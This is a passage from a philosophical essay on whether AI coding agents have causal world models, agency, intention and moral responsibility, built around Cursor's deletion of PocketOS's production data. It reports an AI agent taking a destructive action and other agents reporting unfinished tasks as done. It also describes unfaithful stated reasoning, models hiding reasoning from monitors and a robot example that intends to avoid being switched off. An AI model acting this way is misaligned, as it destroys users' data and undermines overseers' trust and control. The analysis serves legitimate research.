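A model that chooses a rhyme in advance is planning its own text. Representing what an action will do to something else is a further step, and a study cited by Richens and colleagues comes closer to showing it. Bush and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse. The network's designers hadn't given it a model of the game. Using probes, the researchers could tell where the network was going to push the boxes later, and editing these plans changed its moves.

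Developers have started to train language models for this ability directly. For *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team trained a model on more than 10 million records of programs working in terminals, browsers, phones and other settings. The model predicts what the computer will return after a given command. In one example, it predicts that a Python script will run out of memory and gives the error message. Agents that started with the same training did better on seven benchmarks. The team trained for these predictions on purpose, so this isn't an implicit world model. It shows that a language model can learn to predict the effects of commands, but not whether Cursor's model made any such prediction before it sent the delete command.

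### Causal parrots

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) argues that language models answer questions about causes by repeating what people have written about them. Training text contains many causal statements, such as "altitude affects temperature", and a model that has absorbed them can answer correctly without having a causal model.

Some of the evidence that van Duijn and colleagues collect supports the sceptics. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. A system that had worked out the cipher should do about equally well on both. Later models that reason step by step do much better, though the likelihood of the answer still affects their accuracy. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in 2024 with seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle with a full set of clues,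 but when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about what could come next.

Other results are hard to explain as repetition of training text. Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3 a few examples of directions in a small text grid, and it then used other direction words correctly. It could still do this after they rotated the whole grid, but not after they scrambled the directions. GPT-3 could not have copied the rotated meaning of "north" from its training text, because the researchers rotated the grid for the experiment.

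Training has also changed since 2023. The charge that models are parrots concerned models that learn from other people's descriptions of causes, whereas the Qwen team's records contain commands and their results. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that an agent that deletes a file, and then can't open it, has the kind of contact with the world that sceptics said was missing. That contact changes the network only if developers use it for training, and van Duijn and colleagues know of no test of whether it alters the network's internal representations. Such records can also mislead, as the engineers' deletion records did, if they leave out the checks that agents made before deleting.

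The strongest current models also do well at tasks where there is little to recite. Van Duijn and colleagues report that GPT-4 and its contemporaries made up routes and went round in loops in tests with maps and detours. In *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a test of long-distance navigation with several stops, GPT-6 Astra completed 85.6% of tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 73.9%, although five of the eight models tested completed fewer than half. These scores measure behaviour, so they can't show what the models represent. Still, the charge that models are parrots looks out of date as a general description of the strongest ones. It could still be true of a particular answer or command, which matters because responsibility is judged for particular commands.

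### Whether the editing test is circular

Richens and colleagues object to testing for a world model by editing what a system represents internally. The test requires the system's behaviour to adapt correctly to the edits. But under the 2024 theorem, any system that adapts well to interventions must already have learned a causal model, so anyone who assumes that the system will adapt is assuming what the test was supposed to show.

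This would be a serious problem if researchers did assume it. In the taxi experiment, though, Beckmann and colleagues measured whether the network adapted, and it usually failed to when they inserted a random intersection. The objection seems more useful as a warning about interpreting failed edits. If an edit changes nothing, the network may have no model of the relevant state, or it may have one that it doesn't use for this task.

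A related objection, which is harder to answer, is that researchers normally decide in advance which states to look for. Richens and colleagues say this can make it unclear whether the world model is in the network, the probe or the two together. Researchers have a complete list of states to check against for Othello and Manhattan, but nobody has one for the files, accounts and permissions that a coding agent deals with.

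### Stated reasoning

After an accident, people usually have the system's own account of its reasons, but experiments suggest that such accounts are unreliable. In one experiment that van Duijn and colleagues describe, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions in which the first option was always correct. The models began to favour the first option, but they gave other reasons for their choices and generally didn't mention the pattern. When Chen and colleagues (2025) put hints to the answer in their questions, the models used the hints but usually didn't mention them in their written reasoning. In classic psychology experiments, people also confidently gave reasons for their choices that could not have been the causes.

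Models may have some access to their own internal states. Lindsey (2025) inserted the activity pattern for writing in capital letters into a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. In some trials it reported something intense and loud. Van Duijn and colleagues judge that if models have this ability, it is narrow and unreliable. They also describe agents that reported tasks as finished when the computer's state showed they were not.

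Cursor's written apology to Crane is therefore weak evidence of why it sent the command. Reasoning written before an action is better evidence, since the model's later output can depend on it, but such reasoning may be becoming less informative. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they are getting better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

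### Incomplete explanations

The alternative is to explain an action from the network's internal activity, which nobody can yet do completely for large models. Anthropic's researchers write of these models, on their research site *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that "nobody really knows how they work internally". In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda, who worked on the Othello network, describes his team's move to a "more pragmatic vision" built around tasks that test whether their methods help with safety. Anthropic's team made a similar change in December 2026. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that the team would concentrate on safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Tools that translate internal activity into text are more promising, and Anthropic already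 bases some of its monitoring on them, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

A partial explanation might be enough to judge a particular accident. For the PocketOS deletion, it would help a great deal to know whether the model's internal activity represented the volume as production or as staging when it produced the command. Researchers could try to train a probe to detect this, using many examples of both, but they would need access to that activity. For a commercial model, usually only the developer has this access, so a company with an interest in the answer would hold the best evidence about what the system represented.

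## Whether a causal model makes a system an agent

Suppose a probe found that a coding agent has a causal model representing what each command would do. Premise 2 is that a system acting on such a model is a reasoning agent. "Agent" can be read here in a thin sense, as a system that selects its actions for their expected effects, so we can assess the premise without settling any moral questions. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) would make the premise true almost by definition, because it treats the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions as the essential property of an agent. Other accounts of agency emphasize different properties, and they disagree even about whether a thermostat is an agent.

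### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for the strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The strategy works well for a chess program, whose next move is easier to guess by supposing that it wants the opponent's queen than by reading its code. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes Dennett as holding that any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". To avoid counting thermometers as believers, interpretationists like Dennett require that the strategy explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would.

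But behaviour often fits several combinations of belief and desire. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares language models with dogs. We know that a dog wants food, so we can infer what it believes from what it does near an unattended plate. With a language model, we are unsure of both the beliefs and the goals. Anyone assigning blame for the PocketOS deletion would want to know whether the program aimed to protect the company's data and believed the volume was staging, or aimed only to clear the error, whatever was on the volume. The deletion fits both explanations equally well.

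Dennett seems to have become less satisfied with a test based on behaviour alone. According to *Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk on his late work, he suggested in 2017 that genuine minds need parts with their own simpler forms of caring and agency.

### The mouse on the ice

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit meets this definition, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe doesn't, even if it blocks the water perfectly, since it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

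Their main example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and with probability 0.25 it slips and lands on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. A mouse that goes right can get the cheese in two ways, by keeping its footing when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when the cheese is on the left:

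P(cheese | do(go right)) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

P(cheese | do(go left)) = 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

Now an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, and the mouse finds this out over repeated trials. The two figures swap, so a mouse that is after cheese will start going left. It should also switch if the experimenter leaves the cheese alone but makes the ice so bad that the mouse slips 75% of the time. If both changes happen together, right is the better choice again. Writing p for the probability of not slipping and q for the probability that the cheese is on the right, going right beats going left by

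(2p − 1)(2q − 1).

An experiment could fail to detect an agent if it changes q too little to change the agent's best choice. By the formula, if q falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the advantage of going right falls from 0.40 to 0.10, but right is still the better choice, so the mouse has no reason to change its behavior.

Further experiments can identify the mouse's goal. If the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, a cheese-seeking mouse will stop responding to changes in the ice, because its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, such experiments correctly identify which variables are decisions and which are the goals behind them. The most restrictive assumption, in their view, is that each agent has goals which no other agent shares and which its own decisions can affect. The method also reduces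 the problem with the intentional stance, because the experimenter controls what the mouse has had the chance to learn and can then infer its goal from its behaviour.

The procedure's results depend on which variables the experimenter includes. Some reinforcement learning systems consist of an "actor" that picks actions and a "critic" that scores them. The procedure identifies two agents in a detailed description of such a system, but only one in a coarser description. It also assumes that agents don't share goals. When a person and a robot have exactly the same goal, it wrongly assigns all their decisions to a single agent. This is a problem for applying the procedure to coding agents, which companies design to pursue whatever the user wants.

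### Learning what leads to what

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), Patrick Butlin emphasises how a system came to behave as it does. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that action is behaviour governed by thought and requires learning. For example, a bird learns to peck at red pellets because they taste good and because some state of its visual system correlates with red pellets. Butlin objects that AlexNet, a program that sorts images into 1,000 categories, also meets Dretske's conditions but doesn't pursue any goal. Some pattern in its network correlates with pandas, and training links that pattern to the label "panda".

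On Butlin's view, AlexNet lacks sensitivity to instrumental value, the value an output has because of what it makes possible later. AlexNet's label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, a system receives a reward after each action, and the action also affects the situation the system faces next. To do well, the system must therefore learn to reach situations where high rewards are available.

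Butlin's example is DQN, a network that learned to play Atari video games. For each action, DQN estimates the total score that will follow. After acting, it corrects the estimate in the direction of this error:

error = reward + γ × (best estimate in the new situation) − (old estimate)

Here γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that in a game, smashing a vase earns 10 points and ends the round, while opening a door earns nothing but leads to a treasure worth 100. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the system corrects each estimate by half the error. The first time it takes the treasure, its estimate for doing so rises to 50. The next time it opens the door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 50 − 0 = 45, so its estimate for opening the door rises to 22.5. It now ranks the door above the vase, whose estimate can never exceed 10.

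Butlin considers this enough for minimal agency. A thermostat doesn't qualify because it has learned nothing. Dennett had asked why it should matter whether a behaviour came from learning, evolution or a designer. Butlin accepts Dretske's learning requirement but doesn't fully defend it.

Some reinforcement learning systems also have a model of their environment and use it to search ahead. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that these systems are capable of what "may reasonably be called action for reasons". Such a system represents what each action would lead to and how valuable the result would be, and chooses on that basis. So it acts on facts that count in favour of the action, given its goals. Butlin's argument is probably the best support for premise 2 as worded, because the reasoning it describes uses a model of what actions bring about.

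### Agency as a profile

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, thinks that Butlin's standard for acting for reasons is too low. The brain also calculates the likely results of movements, using representations that a person cannot reflect on or consciously experience, and many philosophers would hesitate to say that those movements are made for reasons. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them, but leaves open whether less would be enough. A program that searches through possible moves might easily meet Butlin's standard without coming close to Dung's, so premise 2 is much easier to defend without the word "reasoning".

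Acting for reasons, which Dung calls intentionality, is one of five dimensions on which a system can score high or low. The others are:

- goal-directedness, which at its simplest means aiming for certain states and maintaining them when something disturbs them
- autonomy, the ability to start acting unprompted and to learn about the world instead of relying on what a designer built in
- efficacy, the ability to change the world without someone else stepping in
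- planning, which requires a learned sensitivity to instrumental value and increases with how far ahead the system can look

A system can score high on some dimensions and low on others. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, scores high on everything except efficacy. ChatGPT does nothing until someone sends it a prompt, and a language model without tools produces only text, which a human then has to act on. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, use a similar profile of seven capacities. They find little reason to deny agency to a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room, or to a sponge larva that swims towards light and settles on a reef, provided we remember how limited both are.

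A causal model helps a system plan and achieve the more demanding grade of goal-directedness, in which it calculates the expected value of each action from its likely results. The model doesn't improve efficacy or enable the system to start acting unprompted.

### Five test cases

The four accounts classify the same five systems as follows. Kenton and colleagues discuss thermostats and trained policies, and Butlin discusses thermostats, game-players and language agents. The other entries are what the accounts seem to imply.

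| System | Dennett's intentional stance | Kenton and colleagues | Butlin | Dung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely, if at all | No, except together with its designers | No, it doesn't learn | A minimal goal and some efficacy, no planning |
| Weather simulator | No | No | No | Little or nothing on any dimension |
| Game-player trained without an explicit model | Yes | Yes, while training continues | Yes, minimally | Goals, autonomy and some planning, but effects only inside the game |
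| Trained policy that no longer learns | Yes | No, except together with its training | Apparently yes | The same, with less autonomy |
| Language model with tools and a task | Yes | Yes, as far as it adapts when told of changes | Yes, for many designs | High efficacy and some planning, but it waits for a prompt |

The weather simulator may have the best causal model of the five. It can compute how much more rain would fall on a coast if the sea were two degrees warmer, but it has no goals and chooses nothing. Chai and Railton observe that people don't usually consider AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, an agent, because it only predicts. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) similarly argues that what AlphaFold predicts isn't up to it. So a system can have a causal model without being an agent.

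Dung's account is slightly inconsistent on this point. Dung denies that a pocket calculator has the goal of calculating correctly, because there is no state it keeps seeking out, but credits large language models with the goal of predicting text accurately. If accurate prediction is a goal for a language model, it seems to be one for the simulator too. It seems better to treat all three like the calculator and deny that they have accuracy as a goal.

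The simulator is not a counterexample to premise 2, because the premise concerns systems that act on their models. Suppose engineers connect the simulator to a program that tries out different settings of a dam's gates, picks the setting with the least predicted flooding, and moves the gates. The combined system selects its actions for their expected effects, though its causal model is unchanged. The engineers added a goal, a way of choosing actions and control of the gates. Butlin might still object that the system learned none of this because its designers supplied it all, but the system is an agent on the thin definition.

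### Whether an agent needs a causal model

DQN suggests that a system can be an agent without a causal model. Its designers gave it no model of the games it plays. The network might have developed one anyway, as the Sokoban network developed plans, but its task doesn't require one. The 2025 theorem about world models covers agents that are competent at many different goals, whereas DQN has one goal per game and loses its skill at a game when researchers train it on another. Its estimates also don't specify the effects of its actions, since an expected 50 points could mean 50 for certain or an even chance of 100 or none.

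The case for needing a causal model looks stronger on Kenton and colleagues' definition, but a model seems necessary only for adapting without practice. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, write in a blog post that an agent must have a causal model to adapt, and they promise a proof, apparently Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorem. That theorem is about agents that are told of a change and have to adapt to it without practice. Kenton and colleagues let the mouse learn of a change through repeated trials, so it might adapt through rewards alone, without representing the ice. Adapting without practice is still valuable for a program with access to a production database, since it may get only one attempt.

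### Where the agency lies

If an engineer replaces a heater with a cooler and leaves the thermostat alone, the thermostat will respond to a cold room by making it colder. It doesn't adapt, so on Kenton and colleagues' definition it isn't an agent. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat. The thermostat and the process that created it therefore adapt as a combined system, which counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most policies trained by reinforcement learning. Once training stops, the policy keeps doing what used to work, and only retraining would change it. They conclude that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that created them.

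If a plumber chose the rock to fit the pipe, the rock and the plumber together pass the test, and so does almost any tool taken together with its maker. In such cases the plumber or maker does all of the adapting, which suggests that the plumber or maker is the agent.

Butlin's account is more favourable to the frozen policy. It holds that the right kind of learning gives a system its goals, so a system that has stopped learning apparently keeps them, much as an old bird that can no longer learn still pecks at red pellets for the food. Both accounts trace the behaviour to the training, but they differ on whether the training belongs to the system's own past or to the work of its makers. A bird's training clearly belongs to its own past, while a commercial AI system's belongs partly to each, because the network changed in response to the results of its own outputs but a company decided which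 results to reward.

Unlike thermostats, language models can adapt after training. MacDermott and colleagues borrow Dennett's ranking, in which agents adapt through evolution, experience, planning or learning from others. They put language models at the top because a user can teach them things in a prompt. Kenton and colleagues remark that it is easy to tell people that their actions now have different consequences, and that people usually adapt. If a language model does the same, it would seem to be an agent even without considering how it was created.

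A sceptic could reply that the network has not changed, since it applies the same fixed rule as before and the prompt is one more input. A thermostat with a switch marked "cooler fitted" would also respond correctly once the switch was flipped. But the thermostat's designer had to foresee the cooler and build in the response. Language models can cope with some changes that nobody foresaw, as GPT-3 did when researchers rotated the meanings of "north" and "south" in an experiment. The wider the range of such changes a system can handle, the less its makers' foresight explains what it does. The difference between such a system and the thermostat is therefore a matter of degree, and current language models already differ from it at least to some extent.

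To test a coding agent for this, researchers would need to change the consequences of its actions but not its instructions. They could ask it to free some disk space and mention that emptying the cache now also wipes the customer database. If it frees the space another way, they could add that the database is a disposable copy and see whether it goes back to emptying the cache. A program that only avoids commands with alarming descriptions might pass the first part of the test and fail the second. Even passing both parts once wouldn't prove much. Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Position* that language model agents aren't normal agents, because they inherit the unpredictability of their underlying models even when developers add memory and tools.

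Chai and Railton note that people still set most of the goals of AI agents, which choose only the sub-goals and plans. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) deny that language models are autonomous agents, partly because the models don't generate their own goals. That seems a good reason to deny them autonomy, but not agency in the thin sense, since an employee who carries out someone else's plan still selects actions for their expected effects.

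### Beliefs and desires in language agents

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some existing AI systems, called language agents, have beliefs and desires. These systems combine a language model with software that gives it memory, goals and a way to act. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. For each resident, the software records observations in English, selects the important ones and prompts the language model to plan the resident's day. One resident, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, went around the whole town inviting people, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in the plans.

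Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then go through the leading theories of mental states. On one common view, wanting a party means being disposed to act in ways that would bring one about if your beliefs were true, and the Smallville resident was disposed to act this way. Dennett's view implies the same, since little besides the party connects the resident's many conversations. Other theories require internal states that have meanings and cause behaviour. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of university lecture slides on the debate, language agents are supposed to qualify because they store English sentences in memory and those sentences affect what they do. The main exceptions are theories that tie belief or desire to conscious experience. If AI systems aren't conscious, then on these theories they are borderline believers at best, or have no desires.

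A marionette also moves as if it had beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini exclude it because the puppeteer's beliefs and desires about each movement explain that movement. Cursor differs because nobody at Anysphere or PocketOS had the delete command in mind when Cursor sent it.

Butlin's *The agency in language agents* gives the strongest reply. Its abstract on PhilPeople raises the worry that language agents might not be agents, because they choose what to do by querying a language model. According to the lecture slides, Butlin accepts that many of them are agents. A plain chatbot is a borderline case, the residents of Smallville qualify, and the clearest case is Reflexion, a system that evaluates its own attempts to find out what works.

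But Butlin denies that representing a goal amounts to desiring it. He uses the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who is in a mental state that makes him turn on any radio he comes across, though he sees nothing good about radios being on. Most people would say that he has an odd compulsion and no real reason to turn on radios. Butlin concludes that a desire must do more than steer behaviour, and adds two conditions. The system must use the goal in practical reasoning, where an action counts as a mistake if it doesn't serve the goal. It must also have acquired the goal through a process that tends to make its desires fit together, as when frustration leads people to give up hopes that conflict. The residents of Smallville fail the second condition, because the designers fixed their goals and the software's "reflection" step revises only memories.

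Radioman shows that a state can drive behaviour without being much of a desire. The condition about acquisition is harder to accept. Someone who woke from a head injury with a strong new longing to see the sea would surely want to see it, however the longing arose. Radioman lacks any connection between the radios and the other things he cares about now. Similarly, Shea argues in *Representation and Agency* that agents characteristically have mechanisms for keeping their representations coherent with one another. Cursor listed rules against what it had just done, which suggests that any such mechanism failed on that occasion, though people also break rules they know well.

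Both sides accept that language agents can be agents, so premise 2 doesn't depend on who is right about desire. It depends more on Butlin's condition about practical reasoning, and whether a language model meets that condition is partly an empirical question. In learning to predict text, the model may have learned to work out which actions serve a goal, or only to write what a person with that goal would probably write next.

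## Intention, foresight and blame defined on a causal model

Premise 3 is that a reasoning agent that causes harm is responsible for it. Several researchers have tried to make claims like this precise enough that responsibility can be calculated. Their definitions of intention, responsibility and blame use only an agent's epistemic state (the probabilities it assigns to possible causal models) and numbers for how strongly it prefers one outcome to another. If such a definition is right, a system with a causal model and preferences could be responsible for harm, and we could calculate how responsible. But researchers don't agree on the definitions. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) mentions a well-known textbook that calls the search for a formal definition of intention the road to hell, and describes the problem as open.

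### Intended outcomes and side effects

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose that an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. In their example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to light the fire if he had been sure of getting it anyway. He foresaw that the car would be destroyed but did not intend it, since he would still have wanted to light the fire if the car had been certain to burn anyway.

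With invented numbers, suppose the money is worth 50 to Bob, the garage is worth 20, and he doesn't care about the car. Lighting the fire is then worth 50 − 20 = 30 to him, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the money is guaranteed, doing nothing is worth 50, which is at least as good as 30. If the loss of the car is guaranteed instead, doing nothing is still worth 0. In general, the agent intended the outcome if

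value of the action taken ≤ value of the alternative with the outcome guaranteed.

When an agent has several reasons for an action, none of them enough alone, Ward and colleagues look for the smallest set of outcomes that satisfies this inequality. The definition also covers means to an end. A robot sent to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if someone had already supplied them. For the same reason, it intends to stop people from switching it off before the coffee is ready.

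Lawyers call this direct intent. Indirect or oblique intent also covers side effects that the agent was practically certain of. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) gives the example of someone who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect insurance. The bomber doesn't aim to kill the passengers but knows they will almost certainly die if the bomb explodes. Bob similarly had indirect intent to destroy Alice's car. Most people would blame both for these side effects, so a definition of direct intent can't be a complete test for blame, and Ward and colleagues don't offer theirs as one.

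Both kinds of intent depend on what the agent believed. Ward and colleagues discuss a philosopher's example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis didn't intend to kill his uncle in this way, because in his model the pedestrian was someone else. The PocketOS deletion may have been a similar case. If Cursor mistook the production volume for a staging one, it may have intended to delete a volume to clear the credential error. It would not have directly intended to destroy production data, because even if the data were certain to be lost anyway, asking for help would not have become a better way to clear the error. It would not have had indirect intent either, because it would not have expected the loss.

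The result can also depend on which variables the modeller chooses. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) considers a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, then under the paper's definition of intention, whoever pulls the lever intended to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable covers both, they intended to kill him. Ward and colleagues' definition, which builds on this one, depends on the choice of variables in the same way.

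Someone could do the same with the database by using a single variable for "volume erased and production data lost". A program that erased the volume on purpose would then also have intended to lose the data. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a single variable is right when the agent can't imagine one event without the other. That seems sensible, but applying it requires knowing which variables the program's own model contains, and researchers who probe networks usually choose the variables themselves.

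### Testing for intention

Nobody can yet read a language model's preferences directly, so Ward and colleagues also give a test based on behaviour. A researcher guarantees an outcome whatever the agent does, as in the experiment that gave the mouse on the ice its cheese wherever it ended up. If the agent then acts differently, it intended that outcome. Ward and colleagues prove that the test agrees with their definition of intention if the agent chooses a best policy after any intervention and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

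They first applied the test to networks that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles and collects a coin. One network had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end of the level, so it had not intended to get the coin. Another network, trained with coins in many different places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so by this test it did intend to get the coin.

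Ward and colleagues then tried the test on GPT-4. A user wrote that they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues count this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get the user to seek help.

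In another conversation, they gave GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but continued when the user mentioned an apple instead. When they told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it hinted at monkeys until the user said the word, then moved on to bananas. An agent that intends the means as well as the end would behave the same way.

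The banana test is more convincing than the heart attack test because the comparison with an apple shows that GPT-4 wasn't responding to just any mention of fruit. In the heart attack test, GPT-4 may only have learned that people give different advice once an ambulance is coming. Ward and colleagues present these conversations as demonstrations, and there are too few of them to show how reliably GPT-4 would pass such tests.

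In one demonstration, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, much as Louis didn't recognise his uncle. Or it may have known all along, and the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm. On the first explanation, it didn't intend to teach anyone to make explosives, but on the second it may have. We can't tell from the test which is right, because the added sentence may have changed GPT-4's beliefs or goals as well as guaranteeing the outcome.

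### Intention without a causal model

Ashton and Franklin (2025) argue in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* that an agent can have intentions without predicting what its actions will do. They discuss model-free reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error what to do in each situation and, once trained, in effect look up their next action. Ashton and Franklin compare this to human habits, which philosophers often accept as intentional even though people don't deliberate about them.

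Ashton and Franklin begin with the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's account, on which someone intends a result if she wants it, believes that her action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. A reward for the result could stand in for wanting it. Training could stand in for acting on a belief, because it makes actions that have tended to produce the reward more likely. Ashton and Franklin admit that this may stretch the word "belief" too far. They then turn to another of Duff's tests, on which an agent intends an effect if she would consider the action a failure without it. A system that estimates its future rewards could fail in this sense when the rewards fall short of its estimate.

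Suppose DQN, the Atari-playing network, predicts 50 points for opening a door because there is usually treasure behind it, but this time the room is empty. During training, its learning rule would produce an error of −50. The error would be the same if the predicted points had been for something other than treasure, so it doesn't identify which effect DQN was aiming for. After training, a system usually doesn't calculate this error.

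Ashton and Franklin partly concede this. They argue that explaining or controlling a model-free system's intentions requires a model. An instruction not to lie, for example, is of little use to a system that can't tell which of its actions would mislead someone. They also suggest that a model-free system may count as having intentions only when considered together with the environment that trained it. Part of the intention would then belong to the people who designed the training, as with the agency of a trained policy. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) similarly applies Ward and colleagues' definition to designers, treating an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason an algorithm is built the way it is.

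Even if Ashton and Franklin are right, a system without a causal model could have only direct intent. Indirect intent requires the agent to foresee a side effect, and a model-free system doesn't foresee effects. This is a serious limit because Ashton argues in an earlier paper that algorithms are more likely to do harm as a side effect than by aiming at it.

### Control, causation and belief

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, proposes a definition of responsibility that doesn't mention intention, so it covers side effects as well. An agent is responsible for an outcome if it meets these conditions:

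- **Control:** it had control over its action.
- **Causal:** the action caused the outcome.
- **Epistemic:** it believed that it could have avoided being responsible by doing something else.

Beckers uses "responsibility" to mean something weaker than blameworthiness. An agent must be responsible for an outcome to deserve blame for it, but it can be responsible without deserving blame, as when the outcome is good or when avoiding a bad one would have required a great sacrifice.

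Beckers assumes that an AI system has control whenever its program is running correctly. This is a very low standard, since a working thermostat controls a heater in the same sense, and many philosophers would say that moral responsibility requires more. Given this assumption, whether an AI system is responsible depends entirely on the causal and epistemic conditions.

The causal condition is hard to define when more than one action would have been enough for the outcome. Two assassins shoot a victim, and both bullets pierce the heart at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed the victim. If a shot is a cause only when the victim would have survived without it, neither shot caused the death. Martin van Hees and Matthew Braham, whose 2012 account Beckers takes as a starting point, instead count an action as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of facts that was sufficient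 for the outcome. Each shot was sufficient by itself, and without it nothing is left in its set to guarantee the death, so both shots were causes.

Beckers objects that Braham and van Hees's version of this test can't handle a chain of causes. Suppose two assassins shoot, and the victim collapses from the faster one's bullet before the other arrives. Only the faster assassin caused the death, but to show this the model needs an intermediate step for which bullet hit. Adding such steps creates another problem. If the faster assassin doesn't shoot, the slower one's bullet hits the victim, and the extended test counts the faster assassin's decision not to shoot as a cause of the death. Beckers avoids this by also requiring that the opposite choice would not have caused the outcome by the same route or part of it.

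Beckers also disagrees with Braham and van Hees's epistemic condition. Under that condition, an agent is responsible only if it could have done something that, as far as it knew, was less likely to cause the outcome. Beckers describes two assassins, each with a switch wired to a bomb. The second assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that the first will turn on switch 1, which would set off the bomb. He turns on switch 2, which makes the explosion certain. Because of the wiring, turning on switch 2 causes the explosion only if switch 1 is off (a 40% chance). Leaving switch 2 off would help to cause the explosion if switch 1 is on (a 60% chance). Under Braham and van Hees's condition, the second assassin isn't responsible because he chose the action less likely to be a cause, even though he knowingly raised the chance of an explosion from 60% to 100%.

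Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's approach handles this case because they ask whether the agent could have made the outcome itself less likely. (They don't fully define responsibility, so Beckers builds a definition from their definitions of causation and blameworthiness.) But the approach fails for a firing squad in which every member is certain that the others will shoot. None of them can make the death less likely, so nobody is responsible. Beckers combines the two conditions. An agent should first make the bad outcome as unlikely as possible. If two actions leave it equally likely, the agent should choose the one less likely to cause it. Each member of the firing squad could have held fire, so each is responsible.

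Beckers also rejects the definition of causation that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use. In the counterexample, one person loads a gun for a second, who doesn't fire, and a third then shoots a prisoner because the second didn't. The definition counts loading the unused gun as a cause of the prisoner's death.

For PocketOS, the causal condition is easy to meet, since the data would have survived if Cursor had not sent the command. The epistemic condition is more difficult. If Cursor thought that deleting was even slightly more dangerous than asking first, it was responsible on Beckers's definition. If it was certain that the volume was a staging volume, it thought that neither action could destroy production data, so it was not responsible.

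### Calculating the degree of blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give a formula for how blameworthy an action is. It compares the action with an alternative and starts with how much more likely the action made the bad outcome, according to the agent's probabilities:

δ = max(0, P(harm | do(action)) − P(harm | do(alternative))).

It then reduces the result if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

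degree of blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N.

The extra cost is 0 if the alternative did not cost more. Whoever is judging blame chooses N, which must be larger than the cost of any available action. The larger N is, the less the extra cost reduces blame. The definition includes this reduction because we don't usually blame someone for not giving up their own life to save a stranger. If there are several alternatives, the degree of blameworthiness is the highest value that any of them gives.

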